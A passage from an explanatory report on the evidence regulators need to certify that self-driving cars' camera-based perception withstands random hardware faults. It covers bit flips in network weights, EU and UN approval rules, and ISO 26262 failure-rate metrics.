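# Certifying that self-driving cars' vision systems withstand hardware faults: the evidence regulators would need

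## Hardware faults, camera-based driving and vehicle approval

A self-driving car's vision system turns camera images into decisions about steering and braking. It consists of cameras, memory, processor chips and one or more neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with numerical settings, called weights, that are learned from example images. Like all electronics, the hardware sometimes develops random faults. Cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and years of heat and vibration can wear out a circuit. Many of these faults do no harm, but some change the network's output, so that it misses a pedestrian or detects a car on an empty road. Engineers call this silent data corruption when it happens without a system crash, an error message or an alarm.

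To decide whether such a car may go on sale, a regulator needs to know how often these faults occur, how they alter perception, when altered perception leads to a crash, and how reliably the car's safeguards catch the faults.

### One frame, from the lens to the brakes

In a forward-facing camera, light passes through the lens and then through a Bayer filter, a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters. The camera needs this mosaic because the cells of the image sensor behind it register only brightness. The sensor converts the charge in each cell into a number, and an image signal processor then rebuilds full colour, reduces noise and corrects lens distortion. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists how each of these components can fail. A dead cell leaves a fixed dot, and other sensor defects draw parallel lines across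 the picture. The image signal processor may deliver nothing, which is easy to notice, or it may skip noise reduction and deliver a grainy but recognisable picture of the road, which is harder to notice.

The car's computer stores the finished image in its main memory, along with the network's weights. A flipped bit in the image usually changes one colour value of one pixel, but a flipped bit in a weight changes the function that processes every pixel.

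The next component is the accelerator, a chip built to do the many multiplications and additions that a neural network requires. It fetches the image and the network's weights, then computes the layers in order, passing each layer's results to the next. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) places transient faults in the accelerator's memories, its processing elements and the data paths between them. *AFarePart* (2025) attributes corrupted intermediate results to noisy connections, voltage dips and electromagnetic interference. It attributes corrupted weights mainly to damaged memory contents or transmission noise.

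Depending on its design, a perception network outputs boxes around objects, lane lines, or a path for the car to follow. Researchers most readily use Openpilot, an open-source driving assistant from comma.ai, as an example because they can inspect it. Its network estimates the geometry of the lane, the state of the vehicle ahead and a trajectory for the car. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, point out that the network's last layers compute physical quantities such as distance and speed by simple linear steps, which cannot mask a distortion that arose earlier.

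In many systems a tracker then links detections across successive frames, so that a car missed in one frame stays in the record. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, note that a tracker can smooth out such momentary disturbances. But the tracker's record is also held in memory, where a bit flip can shift an object's stored position or speed. The planner uses the tracked objects to compute a path and an acceleration, which travel as commands over the CAN bus, the car's internal message network, to the steering, motor and brakes. A processor fault in the planner can turn a request to brake into a request to hold speed even when its inputs were correct. Ordinary cruise control faces the same hazard at this last stage, but the neural network and the chip it runs on are a newer problem.

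### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers use three words here that everyday speech treats as one. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics, defines them, and Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, restate the definitions for cameras and other sensors:

- A **fault** is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail.
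- An **error** is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one.
- A **failure** is the end of a component's or system's intended behaviour because of a fault.

If radiation disturbs a memory cell that holds one of a vision network's weights, the disturbance is the fault and the resulting wrong weight is the error. If the network then misses a pedestrian, it has failed. Many errors never reach the outside of a system, as Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues stressed in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). The computer may overwrite the bad value before using it, or may never need it. A component's failure can also stay inside the larger system. If the radar still detects the pedestrian, for example, the car may brake anyway. The number of bit flips is therefore a poor guide to the number of dangerous events, and much of the argument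 about hardware faults is about how much the two numbers differ.

Random hardware faults also differ from design mistakes. A design mistake, such as a logic flaw in a processor, is present in every copy of the chip from manufacture, so two identical chips that check each other will both have it. A random fault occurs in one chip in one car at an unpredictable moment, and a second chip beside it will very probably be sound. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers both, but only random faults can be analysed statistically. According to the chipmaker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, random failures follow a probability distribution, so engineers can predict how many to expect without knowing which part will fail.

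Hardware failure rates are given in FIT, short for failures in time, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A part rated at 100 FIT fails on average once in ten million hours, far longer than any car lasts. But a fleet of a million cars, each with one such part and driving one hour a day, would see a failure about every ten days. Engineers often quote the rate of raw bit flips in FIT too, so any FIT figure needs a note of what it counts.

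### How long a fault lasts

A transient fault is a temporary disturbance that leaves the circuit undamaged. A permanent fault is lasting damage or a defect, such as a circuit line stuck at 1 whatever value the chip writes to it. An intermittent fault comes and goes, for example when a cracked solder joint loses contact only while the board is hot.

These terms describe the circuit. How long the fault affects the car depends heavily on where the bit flips. The accelerator computes intermediate results afresh for each image, so a flip in one of them usually spoils only one frame. But the computer loads the weights once and reads the same copy for every frame, so a flipped weight keeps corrupting the output until that memory is reloaded or repaired. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat a transient flip in a weight as a persistent corruption. At openpilot's rate of 20 frames a second, one particle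 strike that lasted less than a microsecond could affect 1,200 frames in a minute.

Qutub and colleagues instead removed each transient flip after a single image, in both weights and intermediate results, and let only stuck bits persist across a sequence. This is a reasonable way to measure what one flip does to one image, but it understates how long a weight would stay corrupted in a car.

Some networks carry information from one frame to the next. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an outside description of openpilot's software by kvynlim, reports that the older version of its network took in two consecutive frames and contained a memory block for context across frames. In such a network, a corrupted intermediate result can persist into later frames.

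### One flipped bit, worked through

Within a single number, some bits matter far more than others. A 32-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent *e*, and 23 bits hold a fraction *f*. For ordinary values the number is

±(1 + *f*) × 2^(*e* − 127).

A weight of 0.5 has *f* = 0 and *e* = 126, since 2^(126 − 127) = 2^(−1). In binary the exponent reads 01111110.

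Flipping the lowest fraction bit of a weight of 0.5, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, changes the fraction from 0 to 2^(−23) and the weight to 0.50000006. Qutub and colleagues saw no relevant effect from flips in the fraction bits of the object detectors they tested.

If the highest exponent bit flips instead, the exponent changes from 01111110 (126) to 11111110 (254), and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. The network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so the product from this weight is now far larger than all the others in the sum.

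Not every exponent flip has such a large effect. The second-highest exponent bit of the same weight is already a 1, and clearing it shrinks the weight to about 2.7 × 10^(−20), which in effect deletes one weight among millions. If the weight had been exactly 1.0, flipping the top exponent bit would have produced the pattern that the format reserves for infinity. Software can test for infinities, so Qutub and colleagues count such cases as detectable errors rather than silent corruption.

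Many accelerators avoid floating-point arithmetic and store weights as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, which a shared scale factor converts back into real values. With a scale of 1/128, the weight 0.5 becomes the integer 64, or 01000000. Flipping the lowest bit gives 65, a weight of about 0.508. Flipping the highest bit, which stands for −128, gives −64, a weight of −0.5. This is a serious change to one weight, but no single flip in this format can cause a larger one. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) explains that a flip in an integer adds a bounded error, whereas a flip in a floating-point exponent multiplies the value. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) likens the integer scaling to a shock absorber that keeps one flipped weight from dominating a whole layer.

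The weak spot is the scale factor, typically a floating-point number. A flip in its exponent rescales every weight that shares it. Bacellar and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random flip lands there. In a layer of 100,000 eight-bit weights with a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, the shared values take up 40 of 800,040 bits, or about one in 20,000. The risk is small, and protecting so few bits should add little overhead.

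### Wrong answers from healthy hardware

Perception networks also make mistakes when every transistor works. They miss pedestrians in low sun or take a picture on the back of a van for a real person. Standards bodies keep these cases apart: ISO 26262 deals with electronics that malfunction, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, with hazards from systems that work as built but do not perform well enough. One can usually tell them apart by running the same image through the same network on a sound chip. If the mistake comes back, the network is at fault. If it disappears, suspicion falls on the hardware. (For a defective camera the comparison needs a second camera, since the damage is already in the image.)

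Research papers use the word "fault" more loosely. Possenti and colleagues knowingly apply it to rain and fog as well as to broken parts, and Ceccarelli and Secci list ice and sand on the lens alongside dead pixels. A result about "camera faults" in this broad sense may have little to do with random hardware faults. Deliberate attacks also need to be considered separately. An attacker can flip bits, for instance by disturbing a chip's voltage, and will choose the bit and the moment that do the most harm, so failure rates don't describe these attacks.

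### Who takes over

In a car with driver assistance, a human is the fallback. The Star's *UN* (2024) summarises the usual scale of automation. At Level 2, which includes Openpilot, the driver must watch the traffic throughout. At Level 3, the driver may stop driving but must take over when the system asks. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over, at least within limited areas, and Level 5 has no such limit.

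An automated driving system, or ADS, performs the whole driving task within set conditions, which corresponds to Level 3 and above. If a silent fault such as a corrupted weight makes a Level 2 car accelerate towards a lorry, an attentive driver can brake without knowing the cause. A driverless car must detect the fault itself before it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe stop when the ADS cannot go on driving. At Level 3 a driver takes over when the system requests it, but the system makes no request if it has not detected the fault. Experiments on openpilot, a Level 2 system, show how a corrupted weight affects the car's motion, but they therefore cannot settle how a driverless car would respond.

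### Who certifies the car

The European Union and many other jurisdictions require type approval, in which an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. The EU's system incorporates UN vehicle regulations made under a 1958 agreement (European Commission, 2025). The United States relies on self-certification. The manufacturer declares that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator can test them afterwards and order recalls. A type-approval authority can therefore ask for evidence about hardware faults while the design can still be changed, whereas an American regulator may not consider them until something has gone wrong on the road.

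In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems, in two votes on identical texts. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that countries in the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals, while the United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

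Both texts rely on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold that every vehicle would have to meet. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

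For hardware faults, a safety case might start from a claim such as "random faults in the vision computer cause dangerous braking less than once in so many million hours". The manufacturer would then have to support the claim with chip failure rates, results from fault injection (deliberately introducing faults and observing the effects), and measurements of how many dangerous faults the safeguards catch. The assessor has to judge whether all this evidence concerns the same chip, network and car.

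## What vehicle approval rules require about hardware faults

As of early December 2026, the European Union's rules for driverless vehicles and the UN's new rules both require the car to detect faults and respond safely, but neither sets a maximum rate for dangerous hardware faults. The manufacturer decides how rare an undetected fault has to be, and the approval authority judges whether the argument for that figure is sound. The United States has no federal regulation specific to automated driving, and China's mandatory standard takes effect in July 2027.

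### What the EU requires of the vehicle

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the type approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and vehicles that park themselves. Cars whose driver must be ready to take over come under a separate UN regulation on automated lane keeping. Annex II lists what the vehicle must be able to do, and Annex III describes how the authority checks it.

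Point 4 of Annex II deals with faults. The automated driving system must:

- diagnose its own faults and failures (4.1.1)
- evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task (4.1.2)
- respond safely to a fault that does not significantly compromise its performance (4.1.2.1)
- carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving (4.1.2.2)
- signal major failures to occupants, any operator and other road users as soon as it detects them (4.1.2.3).

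Self-diagnosis comes first because the car can't do the rest without it. Read literally, point 4.1.1 is impossible to meet, because it makes no exceptions and silent data corruption raises no alarm. In practice, an authority has to accept that some faults will go undetected, but the regulation gives no figure for the acceptable share.

It gives no time limit for detection either. The duty to signal a failure begins when the car detects it, however long ago the fault occurred. A car at 50 km/h that rechecks the weights in its memory every ten seconds could travel about 140 metres using corrupted weights without breaching this requirement.

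Under point 5, the car should brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe, and stop in the safest possible place. It may leave only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. This works well for a flipped bit in a stored weight, which a memory reload clears, but less well for a cracked solder joint, which may pass every check while the parked car cools and then fail again a few kilometres later.

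The car must also record failures of the driving system, with the time, position and software version. A silent fault produces no entry, so investigators may find a collision in the log with no failure before it and look for the cause in the software.

### One death in ten million hours

Point 7 of Annex II concerns safety over the vehicle's whole life, including wear in its sensors. The manufacturer must show that it gave an acceptable degree of consideration to functional safety, which means safety when something malfunctions. It must also keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as greater overall danger than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service.

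The manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an indicative criterion of 10^(−7) fatalities per hour of operation, which the European Commission derived from accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result is equally free of unreasonable risk.

This is the closest the regulation comes to a number for hardware faults, and it is still some way off. In hardware terms, 10^(−7) per hour is the failure rate of a 100 FIT part. But the events here are deaths, and they include deaths caused by software mistakes or by a network that simply fails to recognise a cyclist. To derive a limit for the vision computer, the manufacturer has to choose two more quantities. One is *s*, the share of the permitted deaths that it assigns to undetected faults in that computer. The other is *p*, the average number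 of deaths per undetected dangerous fault. The highest tolerable fault rate is then

*s* × 10^(−7) / *p* per hour.

Suppose the manufacturer sets *s* at 1% and estimates that one such fault in a hundred kills someone. The limit is then 10^(−7) per hour, or 100 FIT. If it estimates one in a thousand instead, the limit rises to 1,000 FIT. Both limits satisfy the footnote, and the regulation prescribes neither *s* nor *p*.

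No one can check the criterion by driving the car before approval, either. A fleet that exactly met it would kill one person on average every ten million hours, which is about 1,140 years of continuous driving. The EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles caps registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would need about 22 months to cover ten million hours. Deaths from hardware faults alone would be rarer still. The authority therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

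### What the authority inspects

Annex III Part 2 describes that evidence. Under point 3.5.3, the manufacturer must explain what the design does when something fails. Its examples are falling back on part of the system, switching to a redundant system, using different kinds of system for the same function, and switching off automated driving. If a backup takes over, the manufacturer must explain the changeover and the built-in checks and define the limits of their effectiveness. For a vision computer whose second chip repeats every calculation, one such limit would be a voltage dip that disturbs both chips at once. The regulation doesn't require these limits to be percentages.

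Point 3.5.5 requires a safety analysis that works both from possible hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards. It suggests three methods, or any similar one:

- **Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** takes each part in turn, lists the ways it can fail and traces the consequences.
- **Fault tree analysis (FTA)** starts from an accident, such as hitting a pedestrian, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.
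- **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** looks at control actions, such as braking, and asks when giving or withholding each one would be dangerous, even if no part is broken.

Any of these analyses should reveal that the vision computer can output a wrong object list without an alarm, but none by itself shows how often this happens. A fault tree can include probabilities, but the regulation does not require them, and an FMEA can list the silent wrong output without giving its rate.

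The authority then spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable and logical, whether the manufacturer has built what it describes, and whether the validation plans are robust and complete. It may also set minimum coverage thresholds for various metrics when judging the test results. Under this wording, an authority could arguably demand proof that safeguards catch, say, 99% of dangerous faults, but nothing requires it to.

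The manufacturer keeps the detailed analysis but must make it available for inspection, for example at its engineering offices, and retain it for ten years after production ends. The form that accompanies the approval certificate lists the failure scenarios tested, the reasons for choosing them and the results. An authority in another member state that reads this form learns which faults the testers tried but does not see the analysis behind the choice.

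The regulation also requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262, but not that the vehicle meet that standard's limits on hardware failure rates. A competent assessor will probably expect the vehicle to meet them anyway, so the standard may influence approvals more than the legal text requires.

### The unit-fault test

Point 4.1.2 of Annex III Part 2 already requires a simple form of fault injection. The authority must check how the system reacts to a fault in any individual unit by applying output signals that imitate an internal failure. For the vision computer, the tester can intercept its normal output and substitute other signals, without damaging a chip.

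The regulation defines a unit as the smallest division of the system that the assessment treats as a single item for identification, analysis or replacement. An entire vision computer, including its processor, memory and neural network, could count as one unit. The test would then cover only the computer's output, and its value would depend on which signals the tester chose to send.

| Signal sent in place of the normal output | Fault that it could represent | How the car could notice |
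|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Power failure or broken cable | An expected message fails to arrive |
| The same object list again and again | Stalled processor | The message counter stops advancing |
| A car ahead moving at 2,000 km/h | Flipped exponent bit in a computed speed | A range check rejects the value |
| A normal list with one pedestrian missing | Corrupted weight in the network | Another sensor or a second computation disagrees |
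| A car ahead placed 15 metres too far away | Corrupted weight or intermediate result | The same comparison, if its tolerance is tight enough |

Simple monitoring catches a dead, frozen or absurd output, and a unit-fault test will show whether that monitoring works. A list of detected objects that omits a pedestrian is harder to catch. It arrives on time, in the right format and with a valid checksum, because the fault occurred before the computer assembled the message. If no other part of the car detects the pedestrian, the car will drive on normally.

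The wording of point 4.1.2 allows a tester to send such a list but doesn't require it, and doesn't specify how many wrong lists to try, for how many frames or in what traffic. The number of frames matters because a tracker may compensate for one missed frame but not for the long run of missed frames that a corrupted weight can cause.

Even a demanding series of tests would not measure how often each fault occurs. If a tester sends 50 false outputs and the car handles 45 of them safely, the car may still not handle 90% of real faults safely, because the five dangerous outputs may be the ones that real faults produce most often. To calculate diagnostic coverage, an engineer has to weight each kind of fault by its rate, using rates from another source.

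The certificate form also refers to verification under a "single failure". A car can pass every single-failure test even if a hidden defect could disable one of its safeguards. For example, if the function that compares camera and radar stopped working in March, the defect might go unnoticed until the camera computer failed in June. To see what happens then, testers would have to disable the comparison and then inject the camera fault.

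Part 3 of Annex III lists the track and road tests, from lane keeping to parking, and none of its listed scenarios involves a hardware fault. The authority may induce errors during these tests to check self-diagnosis and the minimal risk manoeuvre. Part 3 also calls for showing that perception is adequately robust against malfunctions in its input or sensor data, but it doesn't define "adequately". This covers a failing camera, but a bit flip in one of the network's weights corrupts the network's processing while leaving the camera data intact.

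Simulation can help with scenarios that are hard to stage on a track, although it may not replace the physical tests in Part 3. The manufacturer must show that the simulated results correlate with physical ones. This is fairly routine for traffic scenarios, but for bit flips it would mean comparing simulated faults with faults in the actual chip.

### Valet parking and the 2026 amendment

The 2026 amendment took effect on 24 March 2026, the date of the current consolidated text. It changes none of the points discussed above. Its new Annex V adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park at no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission introduced these requirements to lift the 1,500-vehicle cap for this use.

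Annex V describes its failure tests more concretely than the original regulation does. While the car is driving itself, testers interrupt its wireless link to the car park, cut the data connection of a sensor it needs for its current path, and induce a critical fault in the car park's equipment. They also disable a relevant vehicle system or make it fail. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

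Cutting a sensor's connection simulates a missing signal, which is the easiest fault to detect. The test of vehicle systems is worded more broadly, and an authority could use it to inject a false object list. At parking speeds the car can also stop within a few metres, so a result from this test would be weak evidence about a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h.

The amendment also widens the manufacturer's duties by requiring it to ensure sound safety management through arrangements with any organisation that helps to develop, build or deploy the driving system. This could help with hardware evidence, since the chip supplier often has the best data on how its chips fail. But the duty concerns management processes and gives neither the manufacturer nor the authority a right to those data.

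### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

The two texts that the UN forum approved in June 2026 are UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under the 1998 agreement. Regulation No. 185 was still a draft in early December. Under a notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, a period that ends in late January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has legal force only where a country writes it into its own law.

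Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of Regulation No. 185 deals with "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposed explanation that the three words have no distinct meanings and together cover any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operating conditions. The three words include warnings from other vehicle systems, faults that a human driver would perceive without a warning, and faults within the driving system itself. A corrupted weight in the vision network is a fault within the driving system, so the requirement covers it in principle.

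When the car cannot continue, it has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for the stopped state at the end of a fallback. According to another proposed passage of guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the rules determine when the car must do this, but not how or where it should stop. The drafters expect a full stop with the parking brake on, and they accept that the car may stop in its lane. An amendment to the global regulation, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² for certain fallbacks. Like the EU's figure, it applies only once the car has detected a problem.

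Late detection is a particular problem in cars that rely on a human to take over, because a fault that goes unnoticed for several seconds could use up the time needed for a safe handover. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that such a car should bring itself to a stop if too little time remains for a safe handover.

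The safety case must describe the response to failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises amendments of 10 June 2026 to the global regulation. In the amended text, paragraph 5.3.1.16 covers fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and the removal of automated functions, much the same options as in the EU regulation. A new paragraph, 5.2.1.8.1, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This matters for hardware faults because engineers often inject them in software, where a simulated chip may behave differently from the real one.

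The June amendments also clarify when the detailed rules for confirmatory track tests apply (paragraph 6.3.3.3.1). These tests let an authority check the manufacturer's claims on a real vehicle. According to the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, authorities may also require demonstrations, audits or further tests. Sidley found general behavioural requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no quantitative performance requirements. An authority can therefore challenge a hardware failure rate in a manufacturer's safety case, but there is no common threshold for deciding whether the rate is acceptable.

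In a September 2026 paper, the British delegation pointed out a related weakness in Regulation No. 185. Some requirements in sections 6 and 7 do not match the assessment provisions in section 8, and some have no specific assessment provision. The delegation asked whether to align section 8 with the rest, simplify it or remove it. Until the delegates decide, two authorities could check the same requirement in different ways, and countries under the 1958 agreement would have to accept both approvals.

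### Guidance still awaiting a vote

A guidance and interpretation document should reduce such differences. It explains what evidence can support each requirement and covers driving in both normal and failure situations. GRVA, the UN forum's working party on automated vehicles, reviewed the draft in September 2026, after the drafters had dealt with nearly 60 change requests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA then submitted the document to the forum's November session, with adoption planned for March 2027. If the regulation is not delayed, authorities could receive their first applications under it before the guidance is final.

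One proposed passage would improve the reporting of hardware failures after a car goes on sale. The earlier wording mentioned the failure of an actuator, such as a steering motor. The new wording, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers any hardware failure that compromises the system's ability to perform the entire driving task, and it keeps a provision on degraded computing capability. A defective vision chip would qualify. Manufacturers can report only the defects they find, so these reports will give a lower bound on the true failure rate.

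A second phase of UN work, with draft proposals due by January 2029, will revisit both regulations. Its topics include remote assistance, software updates and end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions. Japan's paper on end-to-end systems warns that investigators may struggle to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. These systems would also complicate a unit-fault test, because they have no separate object list to falsify. The tester would have to falsify the planned path instead, and it is harder to say which wrong paths a hardware fault could plausibly produce.

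### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so regulators mostly examine hardware faults after a car is on the road. Federal safety standards must by law be specific and objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not add the UN text to its own regulations. The federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), did invite comments on the draft, and its *Notice and Request for Comment* left open how the US position might relate to later domestic action.

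On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket to replace its 2017 voluntary guidance. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended. NHTSA has listed 15 potential chapters, on subjects from work zones and emergency responders to crashworthiness and accessible design. None is specifically about hardware faults. The chapters on the safety case, verification and validation, or maintenance could cover them, but even detailed guidance would not be legally binding.

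NHTSA's main powers are investigation and recall, which suit defects that recur across many cars better than isolated faults. On 8 July 2026 it wrote to developers of driverless cars about vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that the agency had found a clear pattern and called the problem a "functional insufficiency". The pattern was visible because many cars with the same software made similar mistakes. A transient hardware fault, by contrast, affects one car once and may vanish when the computer restarts. A regulator that waits for a pattern could miss such faults for a long time unless the manufacturer records enough data to connect them.

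State reports add a little information about hardware faults. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* lists "Hardware issue" as one of nine causes for a system failure. That category would cover both a flipped memory bit and a broken sensor bracket. If engineers never identify the bit flip, they may well report the event as a software issue.

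### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no failure rate for hardware. The UN guidance uses a similar comparison. Human drivers do not suffer bit flips, so either comparison can limit total harm but does not establish how much of that harm hardware faults can be allowed to cause.

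Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also examined whether a supplier could obtain approval for a driving system separately from the car. In an October 2026 paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, they expect independent audits and fewer repeated assessments, but warn of withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. Separate approval could split the evidence on hardware faults awkwardly, because the supplier would know how often its computer produces a wrong object list, but only the carmaker could show how the whole vehicle responds to it.

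China has gone furthest towards a binding national rule. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the driver of a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

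China's delegate told GRVA in January 2026 that the country's national rule builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The provisions in the published summary concern the manoeuvre a vehicle makes after a failure, but set no limit on how often the hardware may fail or how many faults may go undetected.

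## How ISO 26262 limits hardware failure rates, and what the AI standards add

ISO 26262 sets a numerical limit on hardware failure rates, which the approval rules do not. For the most dangerous hazards, it limits dangerous random hardware failures to fewer than one per hundred million hours of operation, or 10 FIT. At that rate, a million cars that each drove an hour a day would together have about four such failures a year.

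ISO 26262 is voluntary. The hardware failure rates it allows are too low to measure before a car goes on sale, so engineers calculate a design's rate from the failure rates of its chips, the share of faults its safeguards catch, and an estimate of how many faults are harmless. That last estimate is much harder to make for a neural network than for an airbag circuit, and the newer standards on AI in vehicles leave the manufacturer to justify it.

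### From a hazard to an ASIL

The analysis starts with a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian. Engineers turn it into a safety goal: the car must brake for people in its path. They then give the goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, based on three ratings of the hazard:

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light to moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that are life-threatening or fatal).
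- **Exposure** runs from E1 (the injury could happen only in rare driving conditions) to E4 (it could happen in most).
- **Controllability** runs from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The standard combines the three ratings in a lookup table, which gives the same result as adding their digits. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

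Suppose the vision system of a Level 2 car misses a pedestrian in a city. The injury could be fatal (S3) and city driving is common (E4). If most drivers would brake in time, controllability is C2, the three ratings add up to 9, and the safety goal is ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability is C3 and the safety goal rises to ASIL D. The permitted failure rate then falls from 100 FIT to 10 FIT, although the chip and the network are the same.

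ISO's (2018) guidelines to the standard describe controllability as the ability of the people involved, including a pedestrian who jumps aside, to control the outcome. An analyst could therefore reasonably argue for C2 when a car with nobody at the wheel is moving slowly through a car park, but the argument is weak at 50 km/h.

These ratings are judgements, and competent analysts can disagree about them. If a manufacturer rates exposure at E3 instead of E4, perhaps because its robotaxis avoid busy districts, an ASIL D goal becomes ASIL C and the permitted failure rate rises tenfold. An assessor should therefore check the ratings before any failure rates.

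According to ISO, an ASIL mainly concerns preventing design mistakes, and it adds numerical targets for random failures. A chip advertised as "ASIL D" has gone through a demanding development process, but the label alone isn't enough to determine how often the chip will fail in a particular car.

### Which faults count

Engineers next list the ways each hardware part can fail and sort these faults by how they could affect the safety goal.

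| Class | Effect on the safety goal | Example in a vision computer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not noticeably raise the chance of violating it | A flipped bit that the computer overwrites before reading |
| Single-point | Violates it alone, in a part that no safeguard covers | A stuck line in an unchecked multiplier that makes pedestrians vanish from the output |
| Residual | Violates it alone, because the part's safeguard misses the fault | Several flipped bits in one memory word that slip past the error check |
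| Detected | Could violate it only together with a second fault, and a safeguard reports it in time | A flipped bit that the memory corrects and logs |
| Latent | Could violate it only together with a second fault, and nobody notices it | A broken comparator that always reports that two processors agree |

Engineers have to classify each hardware fault separately for every safety goal, because the same fault can violate one goal but not another. For example, a fault that deletes a pedestrian from the object list violates the goal of braking for people, but it is safe with respect to the goal of not braking without reason.

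Das and Taylor (2016), in *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, work through an example from electric power steering. The chip that drives the steering motor can fail in a way that turns the wheels unintentionally, at an estimated rate of 28 FIT. A microcontroller checks the motor current and opens a relay if the current is implausibly high. They credit this check with 90% diagnostic coverage, which leaves 2.8 FIT of residual faults. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if the check has itself broken, for example because the relay no longer opens. The 90% comes from an annex to ISO 26262 that provides estimates engineers can use when they have no test data.

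Engineers may count a fault as caught only if the safeguard also acts within the fault-tolerant time interval, the time the fault would take to cause the hazard. If a computer rechecks its weights every ten seconds and a corrupted weight can cause a hazard within two seconds, the check will come too late for about four in five corrupted weights.

Faults in safeguards can also cause harm. *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms*, a conference presentation, distinguishes faults in a safeguard's passive logic, which are harmful only in combination with another fault, from faults in its active logic, which can violate a safety goal on their own. For example, a broken error-correction circuit could change a correct weight.

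ISO 26262 has one more class, for faults that the driver perceives and that do harm only in combination with another fault. A driver who notices a dim display or odd steering will take the car to a garage before a second fault occurs. In a driverless car, these faults become latent unless the manufacturer adds another way to detect them.

### The three metrics

Part 5 of the standard, on hardware, summarises the sorted faults in three metrics. Let *F* be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, *S* the rate of single-point faults, *R* the rate of residual faults and *L* the rate of latent faults.

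The **single-point fault metric** (SPFM) is the share of faults that cannot violate the safety goal on their own:

SPFM = 1 − (*S* + *R*) / *F*.

The **latent fault metric** (LFM) takes the remaining faults and measures the share that are not latent:

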